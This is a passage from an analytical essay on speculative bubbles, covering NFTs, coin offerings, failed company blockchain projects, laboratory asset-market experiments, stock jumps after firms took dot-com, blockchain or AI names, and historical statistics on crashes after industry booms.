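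White's criticism is right, and Nadini and colleagues' data support it, since most of the NFTs that sold were cheap and never resold, even as the market boomed. DappGambl's less famous figures are more informative. Kotaku Australia reported that 18% of 8,850 top collections had a lowest asking price of zero and another 41% were worth between $5 and $100. Most collections had no market value in 2023, but this does not show how much buyers lost. Measuring those losses would require following the tokens that people paid for.

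### Coin offerings

In an initial coin offering, a start-up creates tokens and sells them to pay for a project. Buyers usually get no share of the company or its profits, but hope the tokens will be useful or rise in price. The number of offerings grew from 29 in 2016, which raised $90 million, to 871 in 2017, which raised $6 billion, according to crypto.news' *92 Percent Blockchain Projects Fail Within 1.22 Years, Claims Chinese Report* (2018).

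In *Digital Tulips?* (2018), the finance researchers Hugo Benedetti and Leonard Kostovetsky checked how many of these start-ups survived. They counted a start-up as surviving if its Twitter account was still posting in the fifth month after the sale.

| Outcome of the offering | Start-ups | Still posting |
|---|---|---|
| Reported no money raised, token not listed on an exchange | 694 | 17% |
| Raised money, token not listed | 420 | 48% |
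| Token listed on an exchange | 440 | 84% |

Overall, about 44% were still posting. Twitter activity is a crude measure because abandoned projects can keep posting and working ones can stop. Five months is also a short time.

Investors nevertheless did well at first. Tokens that reached an exchange opened at an average of 179% above their sale price. The average gain was still 82% after Benedetti and Kostovetsky counted unlisted tokens as total losses and adjusted for the general rise in cryptocurrency prices. But nearly all of these sales took place during a boom, so early buyers could sell to new ones whether or not the start-up ever built anything.

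### Did 90% of company projects fail?

*Artificial deja vu*, DT Next's reprint of Lipnickas's article comparing AI to blockchain, says that about 90% of companies' blockchain projects had failed by mid-2019, but gives no source. The number probably comes from a June 2019 press release in which Gartner (2019) predicted that by 2021, 90% of companies' existing blockchain platforms would need replacing within 18 months to stay competitive and secure. Gartner was predicting that software would become outdated, not reporting how many projects had failed. In the same press release, it forecast that blockchain would add more than $3.1 trillion in business value by 2030.

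The Block's *90% of enterprise blockchain solutions will be obsolete by 2021* then relayed a report that as many as 90% of the projects would "fail by 2021". Lipnickas describes the failures as having already happened, at roughly the date of the press release. In May 2019, Gartner had also forecast that 90% of supply-chain projects would suffer "blockchain fatigue" by 2023, which wasn't a count of failures either.

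A similar figure of 92% has a different origin. In 2018 Bitcoinist reported a Chinese research institute's claim that only 8% of more than 80,000 blockchain projects were still active, and that the average project lasted 1.22 years. Both numbers match those in a 2017 Deloitte study of projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Deloitte, a consultancy, called a project active if someone had updated it in the previous six months. Only 10.9% of the 86,034 projects came from organisations, according to Payments NEXT's *Deloitte report says 26,000 new blockchain projects in first six months 2017*, and the rest came from individuals. Among organisations' projects, 15% were active. Deloitte also noted that about 90% of all GitHub projects go idle, which is close to the rate for blockchain projects.

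Most company blockchain projects probably ended early. Gartner said in June 2019 that most never got past initial experiments, and only 11% of the more than 3,000 technology chiefs it surveyed had deployed blockchain or planned to soon. But none of these sources shows that 90% failed.

Successes are also hard to count, because many of the projects that lasted were blockchains mostly in name. A 2019 study from Cambridge Judge Business School found that 77% of the company blockchain networks in operation had little in common with systems in which several parties must agree on a record.

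### TradeLens

Moving a container across the world involves exporters, shipping lines, ports and customs offices, all of which need documents from one another. In 2018 IBM and the shipping company Maersk announced TradeLens, a platform for sharing those documents through a blockchain. By mid-2019 five of the six largest shipping lines were using it, and they carried more than half of the world's container volume, according to ABI Research.

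In November 2022, Maersk (2022) announced that TradeLens would go offline by the end of March 2023. The company said the platform worked but had not attracted "full global industry collaboration" and could not support itself as a business. Maersk did not say how much the project had cost.

Cognitive World's *The Current State and Future Trends of Enterprise Blockchain Technologies* repeats three possible reasons from the Wall Street Journal: competitors don't trust each other enough to cooperate, blockchain systems are complicated, and new technologies take a long time to spread. Distrust seems the best explanation for TradeLens. Other shipping lines had to depend on a platform that Maersk had developed with IBM, even though a blockchain is supposed to let rivals share records without trusting one another. No record-keeping method could settle who should control the platform or profit from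 it.

### The Australian stock exchange

After someone sells shares, the buyer must receive the shares and the seller must receive the money. In Australia, a system called CHESS has handled this since about 1994. Its operator, ASX, which also runs the main stock exchange, decided to replace it with a distributed ledger, a type of shared record system that includes blockchains. The dates come mostly from the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v ASX Limited (No 2)* (2026).

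| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2016 | ASX chooses the start-up Digital Asset to design a replacement |
| December 2017 | ASX confirms that it will use a distributed ledger |
| October 2020 | ASX moves the launch from April 2021, its original date, to April 2023 |
| 21 December 2021 | The project's steering group rates its status "red" |
| 10 February 2022 | ASX announces that the project is "progressing well" |
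| 28 March 2022 | ASX says a delay is very likely |
| 17 November 2022 | ASX pauses the project and writes off A$245–255 million |
| 3 July 2026 | The court fines ASX A$20.5 million for the February 2022 statement |

The write-off covers only ASX's own spending. Brokers and software firms had also built systems to connect to the new one, at what the court called "significant expense and effort".

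ASX had asked the consultancy Accenture to review the project, and Accenture's *ASX CHESS Replacement Application Delivery Review* (2022) identifies the design as one source of its problems. Each message had to travel through a client's connection point to the ledger and back, which added delay. The system tried to process many transactions at once, but those that changed the same shareholding conflicted, so some had to wait. Accenture also advised ASX to think harder about the purpose of the component that gets computers to agree, "given ASX's position as the central market operator". Everyone already relied on ASX to keep the record, so it was unclear why the system needed a way to work without a trusted record keeper.

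Poor management also did a lot of damage. Accenture thought the ledger code was high quality, but found that ASX and Digital Asset reported progress separately, disagreed about what Digital Asset should deliver and worked from conflicting requirements. ASX (2022) told investors that the software was 63% complete. Accenture said that Digital Asset had handed over 63% of it for testing, that much of the work on speed and reliability remained, and that planned repairs would affect about 45% of what had been delivered. Parliament of Australia's *The ASX CHESS Replacement Project* cites an analysis that attributes the failure to project management, beginning with how ASX conceived the project.

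Large software projects that don't use a blockchain often fail too, so the write-off alone is weak evidence against the technology. Accenture's doubts about whether the exchange needed a blockchain are stronger evidence, and in 2023 ASX chose conventional software for its second attempt. The first part went live on 20 April 2026, according to ASIC's *ASX ordered to pay $20.5 million penalty for misleading conduct* (2026), and Sunil and Shaikh report that ASX expects to finish in 2029. In September 2026 the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Assessment of ASX Clearing and Settlement Facilities* (2026) still found shortcomings in ASX's governance and risk management.

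### What people still use

Bitcoin has outlasted most of the projects it inspired. It fell 57% in the first eight months of 2022, to about $20,000, but passed $120,000 in October 2025. Since January 2024 Americans have been able to hold it through ordinary investment funds. It pays no income, so its fundamental value, as defined for shares, is zero and its whole price is a bubble. Defenders reply that gold pays no income either, and people have held it for thousands of years. But gold is also used in jewellery and industry, and cryptocurrencies are still far more volatile. Ether rose above $4,900 in August 2025 and was back near $2,000 when Value the Markets reported on Bieber's Bored Ape in 2026.

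Stablecoins are tokens that a company promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one US dollar. The company typically holds government debt to back them and keeps the interest. About $300 billion of stablecoins were in circulation in October 2025, and Tether, the largest issuer, reported a profit of more than $13 billion for 2024. Tokenised funds are investment funds whose shares are tokens. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, started one in March 2024 that invests in US government debt. Its assets passed $1 billion a year later, while US money market funds, which hold similar assets, had about $7 trillion.

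Blockchains make stablecoins and tokenised funds easy to transfer at any hour and across borders, but holders still have to trust a company to keep the assets that back the tokens.

Counting every transfer overstates how much people use stablecoins to pay for things. In April 2024, about $2.2 trillion of stablecoins moved between addresses. Visa and the data company Allium removed transfers that appeared to come from trading programs or from exchanges moving their own money, which left $149 billion, or about 7%. This figure is an estimate because they had to guess the purpose of each transfer.

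Critics conclude that stablecoins mainly serve speculators, who hold money in them between trades, and people avoiding taxes, sanctions or identity checks. Defenders point to migrants sending money home cheaply and savers in countries with high inflation. Some of this disagreement is about values. An Argentine who bought digital dollars when the government restricted purchases of real ones was both protecting savings and evading a rule, and the blockchain recorded only the transfer of tokens between addresses.

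## Experiments and renamed companies: what enthusiasm does when value is unchanged

A blockchain shows the price paid for an NFT but not its underlying value. Experimenters can avoid this problem by inventing an asset and fixing the payments it will make. Economists have also studied companies that changed their names to match a fashionable technology. A new name earns no money by itself, so a jump in the share price probably reflects something other than a change in fundamental value. The experiments are more precise, but their participants trade small sums for a few hours. The renamed companies traded on real markets, though many of them changed more than their names.

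### A share worth exactly $3.60

Smith, Suchanek and Williams (1988), in *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets*, designed the market that most later experimenters have copied. Each participant started with some cash and some shares in an imaginary company. In the standard version, the company lasted for 15 trading periods, and at the end of each one every share paid a dividend of 0, 8, 28 or 60 cents, with equal chances. The average is 24 cents, so

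fundamental value = 24 cents × number of dividends still to come

This value is $3.60 in the first period, $1.92 in the eighth and 24 cents in the last. After the final dividend, the share is worthless. The experimenters announced the remaining value before each period, so nobody had to work it out. Participants traded much as people do on a stock exchange and kept their dividends and trading profits in real money.

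Even so, 14 of the 22 experiments produced a bubble and then a crash. Porter and Smith reviewed 72 such markets in *Stock Market Bubbles in the Laboratory*. With new traders, prices typically reached two to three times fundamental value. The boom lasted 10 or 11 periods, and each share changed hands five or six times on average. Prices nearly always fell back to fundamental value by the final period.

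In some markets, participants also forecast the next period's price, and the best forecaster won a cash reward. They became optimistic early, but then adjusted their forecasts only after the price had moved, so they missed the jumps and turning points. Comparing the number of buy and sell orders predicted price changes better. When bids to buy outnumbered offers to sell, the price tended to rise in the next period. When the two were equal, it tended to fall by about 24 cents, the amount it should have fallen every period.

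### Changing the rules

Experimenters can rerun a laboratory market with one rule changed, which is impossible with the dot-com boom. Porter and Smith report that when every dividend was exactly 24 cents, bubbles were about as large as when dividends varied, and lasted longer. They conclude that traders were uncertain about one another's behaviour rather than about the dividends. A trader who expects to resell to someone who will overpay can reasonably overpay too, as in Harrison and Kreps's model.

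Allowing short selling did not shrink the bubbles, which counts against Miller's view that a lack of short selling keeps prices high. Interest-free loans made bubbles much larger among new traders, as Kindleberger would have expected. But loans were tested on new traders in only two markets, and short selling in four, so neither result is strong. Limits on how far the price could move in one period made bubbles worse, if anything. During the crash, the price fell by the maximum allowed each period and nobody bought.

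In another test, three graduate students read the 1988 paper and then joined a market with six or nine ordinary participants. The students could sell short and could see the number of bids and offers. When the others had already traded in one such market, the students kept prices close to fundamental value. When the others were new, the price stayed high, even though by period 11 the students had sold as many shares as the rules allowed. The students then had to buy back the shares they had borrowed, which kept the price above fundamental value even in the last period.

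Professional knowledge offers only some protection against bubbles. One of the worst bubbles in the original experiments involved business people from Tucson, Arizona. Weitzel, Huber and colleagues (2020), in *Bubbles and Financial Professionals*, ran 116 markets with 412 finance professionals and 502 students. The professionals' prices were closer to fundamental value than the students', but their markets still formed bubbles when traders started with a lot of cash or received more during trading.

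### Experience helps until conditions change

Bubbles shrink when the same people come back and trade again. Porter and Smith's averages for the standard market are:

| Earlier sessions | Swing in mispricing | Length of boom | Times each share changed hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.36 | 9.2 periods | 5.8 |
| One | $2.70 | 5.5 periods | 3.0 |
| Two | $0.36 | 3.0 periods | 1.6 |

The swing is the difference between the largest overpricing and the largest underpricing (converted here to dollars). The last two rows are based on only four and three markets, but later work supports them. Dufwenberg, Lindqvist and Moore (2005), in *Bubbles and Experience*, found that bubbles were much smaller even when only a minority of traders had experience. Huber, Holzmeister and colleagues (2025), in *Do Experimental Asset Market Results Replicate?*, repeated tests from four well-known studies with 1,544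 participants. Only 3 of the 14 results originally reported as statistically significant held up. Findings about emotions, self-control and gender failed to replicate, but experience again reduced bubbles.

What traders learn in one market may not carry over to another. Hussam, Porter and Smith (2008), in *Thar She Blows*, took people who had learned to trade at fundamental value, gave them much more cash and made the dividends more uncertain, and the bubble came back. Other groups, who traded under the new conditions from the start, still showed some tendency to bubble in their third session. In *Experience Does not Eliminate Bubbles*, Kopányi-Peuker and Weber (2018) organised the market differently and found that large bubbles persisted through all three rounds. An investor who remembers March 2000 is more like the experienced traders in *Thar She Blows* than like people repeating an identical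 game, because the companies, the sums of money and the technology have all changed since.

### Did the participants understand the share?

Shares in the 1988 design lost 24 cents of value on a fixed schedule until they were worthless, which most real shares don't do. Critics of the design suspect that participants mistakenly expected them to hold their value like ordinary shares.

Michael Kirchler, Jürgen Huber and Thomas Stöckl tested this in *Thar She Bursts* (2012). Their questionnaire showed that many participants did expect the value to stay constant. When the experimenters described the shares as stock in a gold mine that would run out, mispricing fell sharply, although the payments were the same. Prices were also much more accurate when the fundamental value was constant.

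Vivian Lei, Charles Noussair and Charles Plott had already found evidence of confusion in 2001. They ran markets in which buyers could not resell, so nobody could buy in the hope of selling to someone more optimistic. Prices still rose above fundamental value and crashed. They also concluded that much of the trading in the usual design happens because participants have nothing else to do.

In *Thar She Blows Again*, Baghestanian and Walker dispute the remedy, arguing that bubbles return when experimenters reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. If they are right, some traders who priced the share correctly may have copied a figure without understanding it.

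Confusion therefore probably explains many of the original bubbles, so the rate of 14 out of 22 can't be used to estimate how often real markets have bubbles. The effect of extra cash is harder to dismiss as confusion, since it also appeared among finance professionals and people who had already learned to price the share.

Researchers have also tried language models as traders. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), the models mostly kept prices near fundamental value. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) traces price movements in an adapted version of the 1988 market to rules of thumb in the models' written reasoning. These results are weak evidence about human investors. The models' training data probably included accounts of the 1988 experiment, so a model that prices the share correctly may only have recognised the exercise.

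### How to measure the effect of a name

The imaginary company had no technology and no publicity, so these markets can't show what hype adds to a price, but studies of renamed companies give a rough estimate.

They use a method called an event study. Researchers first estimate how a share normally moves with the market, and then subtract that movement from what the share did around the announcement:

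abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the market's movement

Suppose a share usually moves 1.5 times as much as the market. If the market rises 2% on the day of the announcement and the share rises 10%, the abnormal return is 7%. Researchers add up these figures over several days and average them across companies. The method can't separate the effect of the new name from the effect of anything else the company announced at the same time.

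### Adding and dropping "dot-com"

Companies were changing their names to attract investors before the internet existed. Around 1960, when investors wanted anything that sounded electronic, a company that sold records and record players door to door changed its name from American Music Guild to Space-Tone. Its shares went on sale at $2 and reached $14 within weeks.

*A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), by Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau, examines 95 companies that took internet names in 1998 and 1999 and reports an average abnormal return of 74% over the ten days around the announcement. In *Name Changes*, Rau stresses that companies with little internet business gained about as much as companies with a lot, and that the shares did not drift back down afterwards. Rau calls the increase permanent, which is too strong a word because the companies changed their names so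 soon before the crash of 2000.

Lee (2001) also found in *What's in a name.com?* that prices rose, and that they rose significantly more when the company made other strategic moves along with the name change. So investors may have paid some attention to the business as well.

After the crash, companies hurried to remove "dot-com" from their names. Cooper, Rau and colleagues found that the shares of these companies earned an abnormal return of about 64% over sixty days. Adding the word in 1999 and dropping it two years later could hardly both have been good news about profits, unless the business had also changed. The same researchers found that investment funds that changed their names to suit a popular style attracted about 30% more new money than expected over the next year, although their performance did not improve.

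Companies whose shares rose even though they did nothing provide better evidence of confusion. Lamont's *Name changes as a bubble symptom* describes Greenland Technologies, a New Jersey maker of industrial machinery whose shares jumped in January 2026 on political news about the island of Greenland. Shares of several companies with "quantum" in their names but no quantum computers also rose steeply in late 2024. Neither the political news nor the word "quantum" was news about the companies' profits.

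### Iced tea and blockchain

In December 2017 the drinks maker Long Island Iced Tea Corp. renamed itself Long Blockchain Corp. Nasdaq had been threatening to remove its shares from the exchange, and the company did not yet have a blockchain partner, according to Intelligize's *Allbirds Does Some Sole Searching*. Lamont says the shares rose almost 300%, while Intelligize says more than 400% in a day. Nasdaq delisted the company in 2018. In 2021 the US Securities and Exchange Commission cancelled the registration of its shares and accused three people of insider trading around the announcement.

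Other blockchain names also brought quick gains, but studies differ on how long the gains lasted. Keenable's *Rename pops of 129–582% in a day, but the gains mostly melt* (2026), a survey that a program compiled from web pages, gives results from several studies. Across 82 companies in 13 countries, the average gain was 32% the next day but only 3.5% after 30 days. In a study of 40 companies, most of the gain had also gone within about a month. In a study of ten, the gain lasted for two months, but ten companies are too few to outweigh the other results.

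### The AI names

Lamont counted 33 companies on the main US exchanges that took AI-related names between the start of 2023 and April 2026, more than half of them in 2025. Some already had names that reflected earlier fashions. The NFT Gaming Company became Gaxos.ai, and Global Mofy Metaverse became Global Mofy AI. For most of the companies on his list, Lamont knew of no spectacular price rises.

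Allbirds, which made wool shoes, was worth more than $3 billion in 2021 but only $22 million by April 2026. It announced that it would move into AI as NewBird AI, and its shares rose 582% in a day. Part of the rise may have come from a short squeeze, since investors had sold short almost a fifth of the shares. When a price jumps, short sellers who want to limit their losses have to buy, which pushes the price up further. GMT8 Press later reported that the shares were 63% below their high.

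A more systematic study by Hongcheng Wang suggests a smaller but real effect. Wang found 58 AI-themed name changes in the United States since 2021 and examined the 35 that did not result from a merger or takeover. The companies' average abnormal return was 21% to 29% over a few days. One jump like Allbirds' would add nearly 17 percentage points to the average of a sample this small, but the result held when Wang removed extreme cases. It also held in a comparison with companies that had taken new names unrelated to AI.

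| Name change | Companies | Average gain | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a dot-com name, 1998–99 | 95 | 74% over ten days | No decline found before the crash |
| To a blockchain or cryptocurrency name | 82 | 32% on the next day | 3.5% after 30 days |
| To an AI name, since 2021 | 35 | 21–29% over a few days | Mixed |

The percentages cover different periods and the researchers adjusted for the market in different ways, so the table does not prove that investors have become harder to fool. For the AI names, Keenable cites a Financial Times count of at least 27 companies. At its peak, their combined value was $8.7 billion (106%) higher than before the announcements. They later lost more than half of that gain, and seven ended up worth less than before the announcements. Measuring from the peak makes both the rise and the fall look larger.

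Some of these companies really had changed their business. Interactive Brokers' *AI Rebrands* (2026) singles out Cipher Digital, which used to mine cryptocurrency and now supplies computing infrastructure for AI. Cipher already had the kind of site and power supply AI companies want, so part of its higher share price could reflect higher expected profits.

### Who gains from the new name

A company can sell new shares during a brief price rise and keep the money after the price falls. Wang found that companies that took AI names went on to raise significantly more outside capital than other renamed companies, mostly by issuing shares. Suppose a company has 10 million shares at $1 each and needs $2 million. It must sell 2 million new shares, which leaves the old owners with 83% of the company. If a new name lifts the price to $1.25, it needs to sell only 1.6 million, and the old owners keep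 86%. When the price falls back, the new shareholders bear much of the loss, so the renaming has helped the old owners even if the company never earns anything from AI.

Companies can legally adopt a fashionable name, but they can't lie to investors about their technology. The SEC calls exaggerated claims about AI "AI washing", and its first cases concerned specific false statements. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had misrepresented their use of AI. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for drive-through restaurants, had misled investors about how often people had to help take the orders. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate. They alleged that he had raised more than $42 million by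 describing the app's purchases as automated when contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed them by hand.

These cases show that some companies oversold their AI, but not how common this is, because regulators choose which companies to pursue. They also show that the law is a limited check on hype, since a shoe company that truthfully announces an unlikely plan has not deceived anyone.

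### From Allbirds to Nvidia

Almost all of the 95 dot-com companies traded outside the main exchanges, and most of the companies with AI names are tiny. Few analysts follow such shares, and short sellers may struggle to borrow them, so a few excited buyers can move the price a long way. Allbirds became the most talked-about share of the week by gaining only $126 million in market value. The same gain would have raised the value of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, by less than 0.003%.

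In *Could a new moniker for Facebook help falling stock prices?*, from the David Eccles School of Business, Cooper expected a new name to do little for Facebook because the company was so large and widely followed. The shares rose about 1.5% on the day in October 2021 when it became Meta, and a year later they had lost more than two-thirds of their value. One company is weak evidence, but its shares showed nothing close to the 74% average gain.

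Lamont thinks the small companies still offer a clue about the large ones. In 1999, companies with internet names on obscure markets showed what kind of stock investors wanted, and Cisco turned out to be overpriced too. But Nvidia had annual revenue of $216 billion when Lamont wrote, while Myseum, whose shares rose 129% when it became Myseum.AI, had revenue of $550. In April 2026, Lamont doubted that the US market as a whole was in a bubble, because companies were not yet selling unusually large amounts of new stock.

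## Statistics on many technologies: how regular the pattern is

Shares in US software companies more than doubled in the two years to August 1978, then rose another 128% over the next two years. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) lists the episode, but popular histories of speculation leave it out because there was no crash. Tulips, railways and dot-com companies are famous largely because their prices collapsed.

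A list of famous cases therefore can't supply a base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurred in a set of earlier cases. Suppose prices boom in 100 industries and crash in 20 of them. If historians write about 15 of the crashes and only one of the 80 booms that ended without a crash, a reader who counts the published cases will find that 15 of 16 booms crashed, a rate of 94%, when the true rate is 20%.

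Lists of important technologies have the opposite fault. They include railways and the internet but not the inventions that attracted money and then disappeared, so a crash looks like a stage on the way to success. Researchers can avoid both errors by setting a rule in advance, such as a doubling of prices within two years, finding every case that meets it, and looking at what happened next.

### How many technologies complete the hype cycle

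Gartner's curve combines two older ideas, which Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, examine separately. One is that public excitement about a new thing rises quickly and then fades. The other is the S-curve, on which a technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches its limits. Adding the two together produces a peak, a trough and a plateau, but only if the timing is right. In this invented example, excitement peaks at 100 in year 2 and the technology's maturity eventually reaches 60:

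| Year | Excitement | Maturity, if progress is late | Sum | Maturity, if progress is early | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 1 | 101 | 16 | 116 |
| 5 | 1 | 16 | 17 | 53 | 54 |
| 10 | 0 | 59 | 59 | 60 | 60 |

If progress comes late, the total falls to 17 before it recovers. If progress comes early, the total drops to 54 and then rises to 60, which hardly counts as a trough. If the technology never matures, the total falls to zero and stays there. The two quantities also have different units, so it isn't clear what adding a number of news articles to a level of technical performance would measure.

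Testing whether real technologies follow the curve requires counting how many do. Steinert and Leifer combined Gartner's charts from different years, which lets researchers follow technologies from one year to the next. In *The hype cycle model* (2016), Ozgur Dedehayir and Martin Steinert later searched Gartner's technology databases for hype cycles. They found the records too inconsistent to support the model, and suggested that researchers look for peaks and disappointments without assuming the whole curve.

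Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, reviewed two decades of Gartner's annual charts of emerging technologies, which had included more than 200 technologies, in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). By Mullany's count, Gartner spotted only a handful early that then followed the curve roughly as expected, among them cloud computing and 3D printing. About 50 appeared for only one year. Of those that stayed longer, about a fifth became obsolete before they had any real success. The charts also left out some technologies that companies adopted widely, such as NoSQL databases, which store data that doesn't fit neatly into tables, and software that lets one standard server do the work of several.

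Mullany had to judge which technologies had succeeded, and Gartner sometimes renamed or merged entries, so a technology that disappeared from the charts had not always failed. But even if he misjudged dozens of cases, most technologies would still not have followed the whole curve.

Gartner presents the chart as a way for companies to decide when to adopt a technology, given their industry and appetite for risk. A company willing to lose money on some projects might adopt early, while a more cautious one would first compare costs and benefits carefully. The chart can be useful for this even if it predicts nothing, because managers can use it as a reminder that publicity usually arrives before a reliable product. But it doesn't help a manager decide whether to wait out the trough or abandon the project, because it shows every technology recovering, when by Mullany's count many do not.

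### Share prices after major innovations

Gartner's charts track attention and maturity, but other researchers have studied share prices. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2018) tested the share prices of companies behind 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000, and found bubbles in 73% of cases. A bubble here means a rapid rise and subsequent fall in price, detected with statistical tests, so the figure doesn't show that prices exceeded fundamental value.

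The bubbles were larger when the innovation was more radical, when the public knew more about it, and when it could create business for other companies, as the smartphone did for app developers. The companies typically sold new shares during the bubble, and more in bigger bubbles. Their shares also beat the market on average from the start of the bubble to the end, so the fall did not wipe out the whole gain, though someone who bought at the top could still have lost a lot.

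In INFORMS's *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018), Alina Sorescu criticises earlier researchers for identifying bubbles with hindsight. Statistical tests reduce that problem, but the innovations themselves were still chosen with hindsight, since nobody in 1830 knew which innovations of the next 170 years would be major. Choosing only successes can create a pattern of rise and fall, as in Pástor and Veronesi's simulations. The 73% figure is the rate among innovations that turned out to matter, and an investor in a new technology doesn't yet know whether it will be one of them.

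*Bubbles and the Value of Innovation* (Haddad, Ho and Loualiche, 2022) avoids most of this difficulty by studying more than a million patents, the great majority of which never became famous. During bubbles, an innovation raised its owner's share price by 40% more than later results justified. Competitors' share prices moved little, although they lost customers to the innovator and their profits suffered. Both pricing errors made the industry as a whole look more valuable than it was, because investors counted the same future sales twice.

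### Industries that double in two years

The economist Eugene Fama defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline", and argues that nobody has found a reliable way to predict the decline. Greenwood, Shleifer and You tested this claim. They divided US companies into 48 industries and looked for every case from 1928 to 2012 in which an industry's shares returned at least 100% in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. They also required a return of at least 50% over five years, to exclude industries that were only recovering from a slump.

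They found the 40 run-ups that *Why Bubbles Occur* cites, of which 21 (53%) ended in a crash, meaning a fall of at least 40% from any point in the following two years. In an ordinary two-year period, an industry had a 14% chance of a crash. They then repeated the count with other thresholds for the run-up:

| Two-year rise | Number of run-ups | Crashed within two years | Large further gain | Average return over the next two years, compared with the market |
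|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 20% | +3% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 14% | +1% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 18% | 0% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 10% | −14% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 13% | −10% |

A "large further gain" means that the industry returned at least 40% more than Treasury bills, which are short-term government debt, over the next two years.

The row for 100% looks contradictory, since the chance of a crash nearly quadrupled while the average industry kept pace with the market. One reason is that the industries that didn't crash did very well. The 21 that crashed returned −42% on average over two years, and the other 19 returned +46%. The overall average is

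(21 × −42% + 19 × 46%)/40 ≈ 0%

The other reason is that prices often rise further before they crash. Computer hardware shares met the threshold in March 1999. They rose another 113% over the next 17 months before they collapsed, and in March 2001 they were 32% below their March 1999 level. An investor who sold them short in March 1999 would have faced a loss larger than the original bet before the crash began. Across the 21 crashes, prices peaked about six months after the industry met the threshold and rose 30% in the meantime.

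Fama is therefore right that a doubling alone is no reason to expect returns below the market's. But the market itself did badly after these run-ups, and Treasury bills beat the booming industries by 10 percentage points over two years. Industries normally beat bills by an average of 21 points over two years. The shortfall is large, though there are too few separate episodes to rule out chance.

The 40 cases are also less independent than they look. Four of the industries that crashed were part of the 1929 boom and four were part of the dot-com boom, so two events account for eight of the 21 crashes. Several of the others, including tobacco, restaurants and coal, had little to do with new technology.

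Greenwood and colleagues partly answered the first objection with data from other countries. They found 107 run-ups in 31 countries, of which 53 crashed, again about half. Foreign industries are more volatile, so their ordinary crash rate was higher, at 24%, and a run-up roughly doubled the risk of a crash, compared with roughly quadrupling it in the United States. However, many of these run-ups belonged to the same worldwide booms as the American ones.

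They also looked for warning signs that could separate the run-ups that crashed from those that didn't. The crashes more often followed rising volatility, a burst of new share sales, faster gains among younger companies than older ones, and price rises that sped up towards the end. Heavy trading accompanied both kinds of run-up, so it didn't help to tell them apart. Sales growth didn't help either in the US data. The run-ups that crashed had rising sales too, which weakens the argument that rising sales justify high share prices. With only 40 cases and many possible signs, some would seem to work by luck, but at least five still predicted returns after they corrected for this.

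### Why other counts find fewer crashes

The financial historian William Goetzmann (2015) reaches a more reassuring conclusion from whole national stock markets. *Bubble Investing* uses yearly returns for about 40 markets from 1900 to 2014, including some that wars and revolutions closed. A market doubled in a single year 72 times. In the next year, six of the 72 doubled again and three lost at least half their value: Argentina in 1977, Austria in 1924 and Poland in 1994. Five years after the doubling, 15% were below half their end-of-boom level, while 27% had at least doubled again.

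The studies disagree mostly because they count different things:

| Study | What boomed | What counts as a crash | Crash rate after a boom | Ordinary crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwood and colleagues | US industry, doubled in two years | A 40% fall from any point within two years | 53% | 14% |
| Greenwood and colleagues | Foreign industry, doubled in two years | The same | 50% | 24% |
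| Goetzmann | National market, doubled in one year | Half the value or less one year later | 4% | 2% |
| Goetzmann | The same | Half the value or less five years later | 15% | 6% |
| Goetzmann | National market, doubled in three years | Half the value or less five years later | 10% | 6% |

A national market contains banks, food companies and utilities as well as fashionable companies, so it rarely falls by half. Goetzmann also compares prices only at fixed dates. If a market rises 60% and then falls 50%, it ends 20% below where it began. Greenwood and colleagues would count that 50% fall as a crash, but Goetzmann wouldn't. In every row, though, a boom makes a crash more likely than usual.

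The industry figures are the closer comparison for AI, since most of the excitement concerns a few kinds of company. But an industry has to rise very fast to meet Greenwood and colleagues' threshold. The Nasdaq composite, for example, would not have qualified on its rise from October 2022 to early 2025, because it took that long to nearly double and the rest of the market was rising too.

One of Goetzmann's early examples shows that a price that looks too high can last for decades. Shares in the Casa di San Giorgio, a Genoese financial institution that managed government contracts, doubled in price in 1602, and their yield fell from 3% to 1.5%. They did not return to their earlier price until 1683.

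Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, counted booms in an index of large American companies. After a rise of at least 50% in three years, the market was almost three times as likely to gain another 50% within five years as to lose the entire earlier rise. They conclude that further booms outnumber full reversals at every threshold, but their figures for the largest booms contradict this. There were 65 months in which the index had doubled over the previous three years. Seven of them preceded another doubling within five years, and ten preceded a full reversal. They acknowledge that the 65 months overlap and may come from only a few separate booms, so neither count is strong evidence.

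They also repeated the industry study with data from 1871 to 1938 and with modern data up to 2024. They found 52 industry booms in the older data and 48 in the newer, and in both sets prices were roughly flat on average after a boom. The older data is a useful check because it includes decades that Greenwood and colleagues did not examine.

The two teams interpret the crashes differently. Goetzmann and colleagues think booms lead to higher volatility, which makes both large gains and large losses more likely. Greenwood and colleagues found that a run-up raised the chance of a crash even among industries that had been equally volatile, but did not raise the chance of another large gain. Investors who can wait out a fall have little reason to sell if a boom only makes prices swing more widely in both directions, but selling some shares makes sense if it makes large losses more likely without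 doing the same for large gains. Greenwood and colleagues' comparison addresses the question more directly, but their result depends heavily on a few market-wide collapses.

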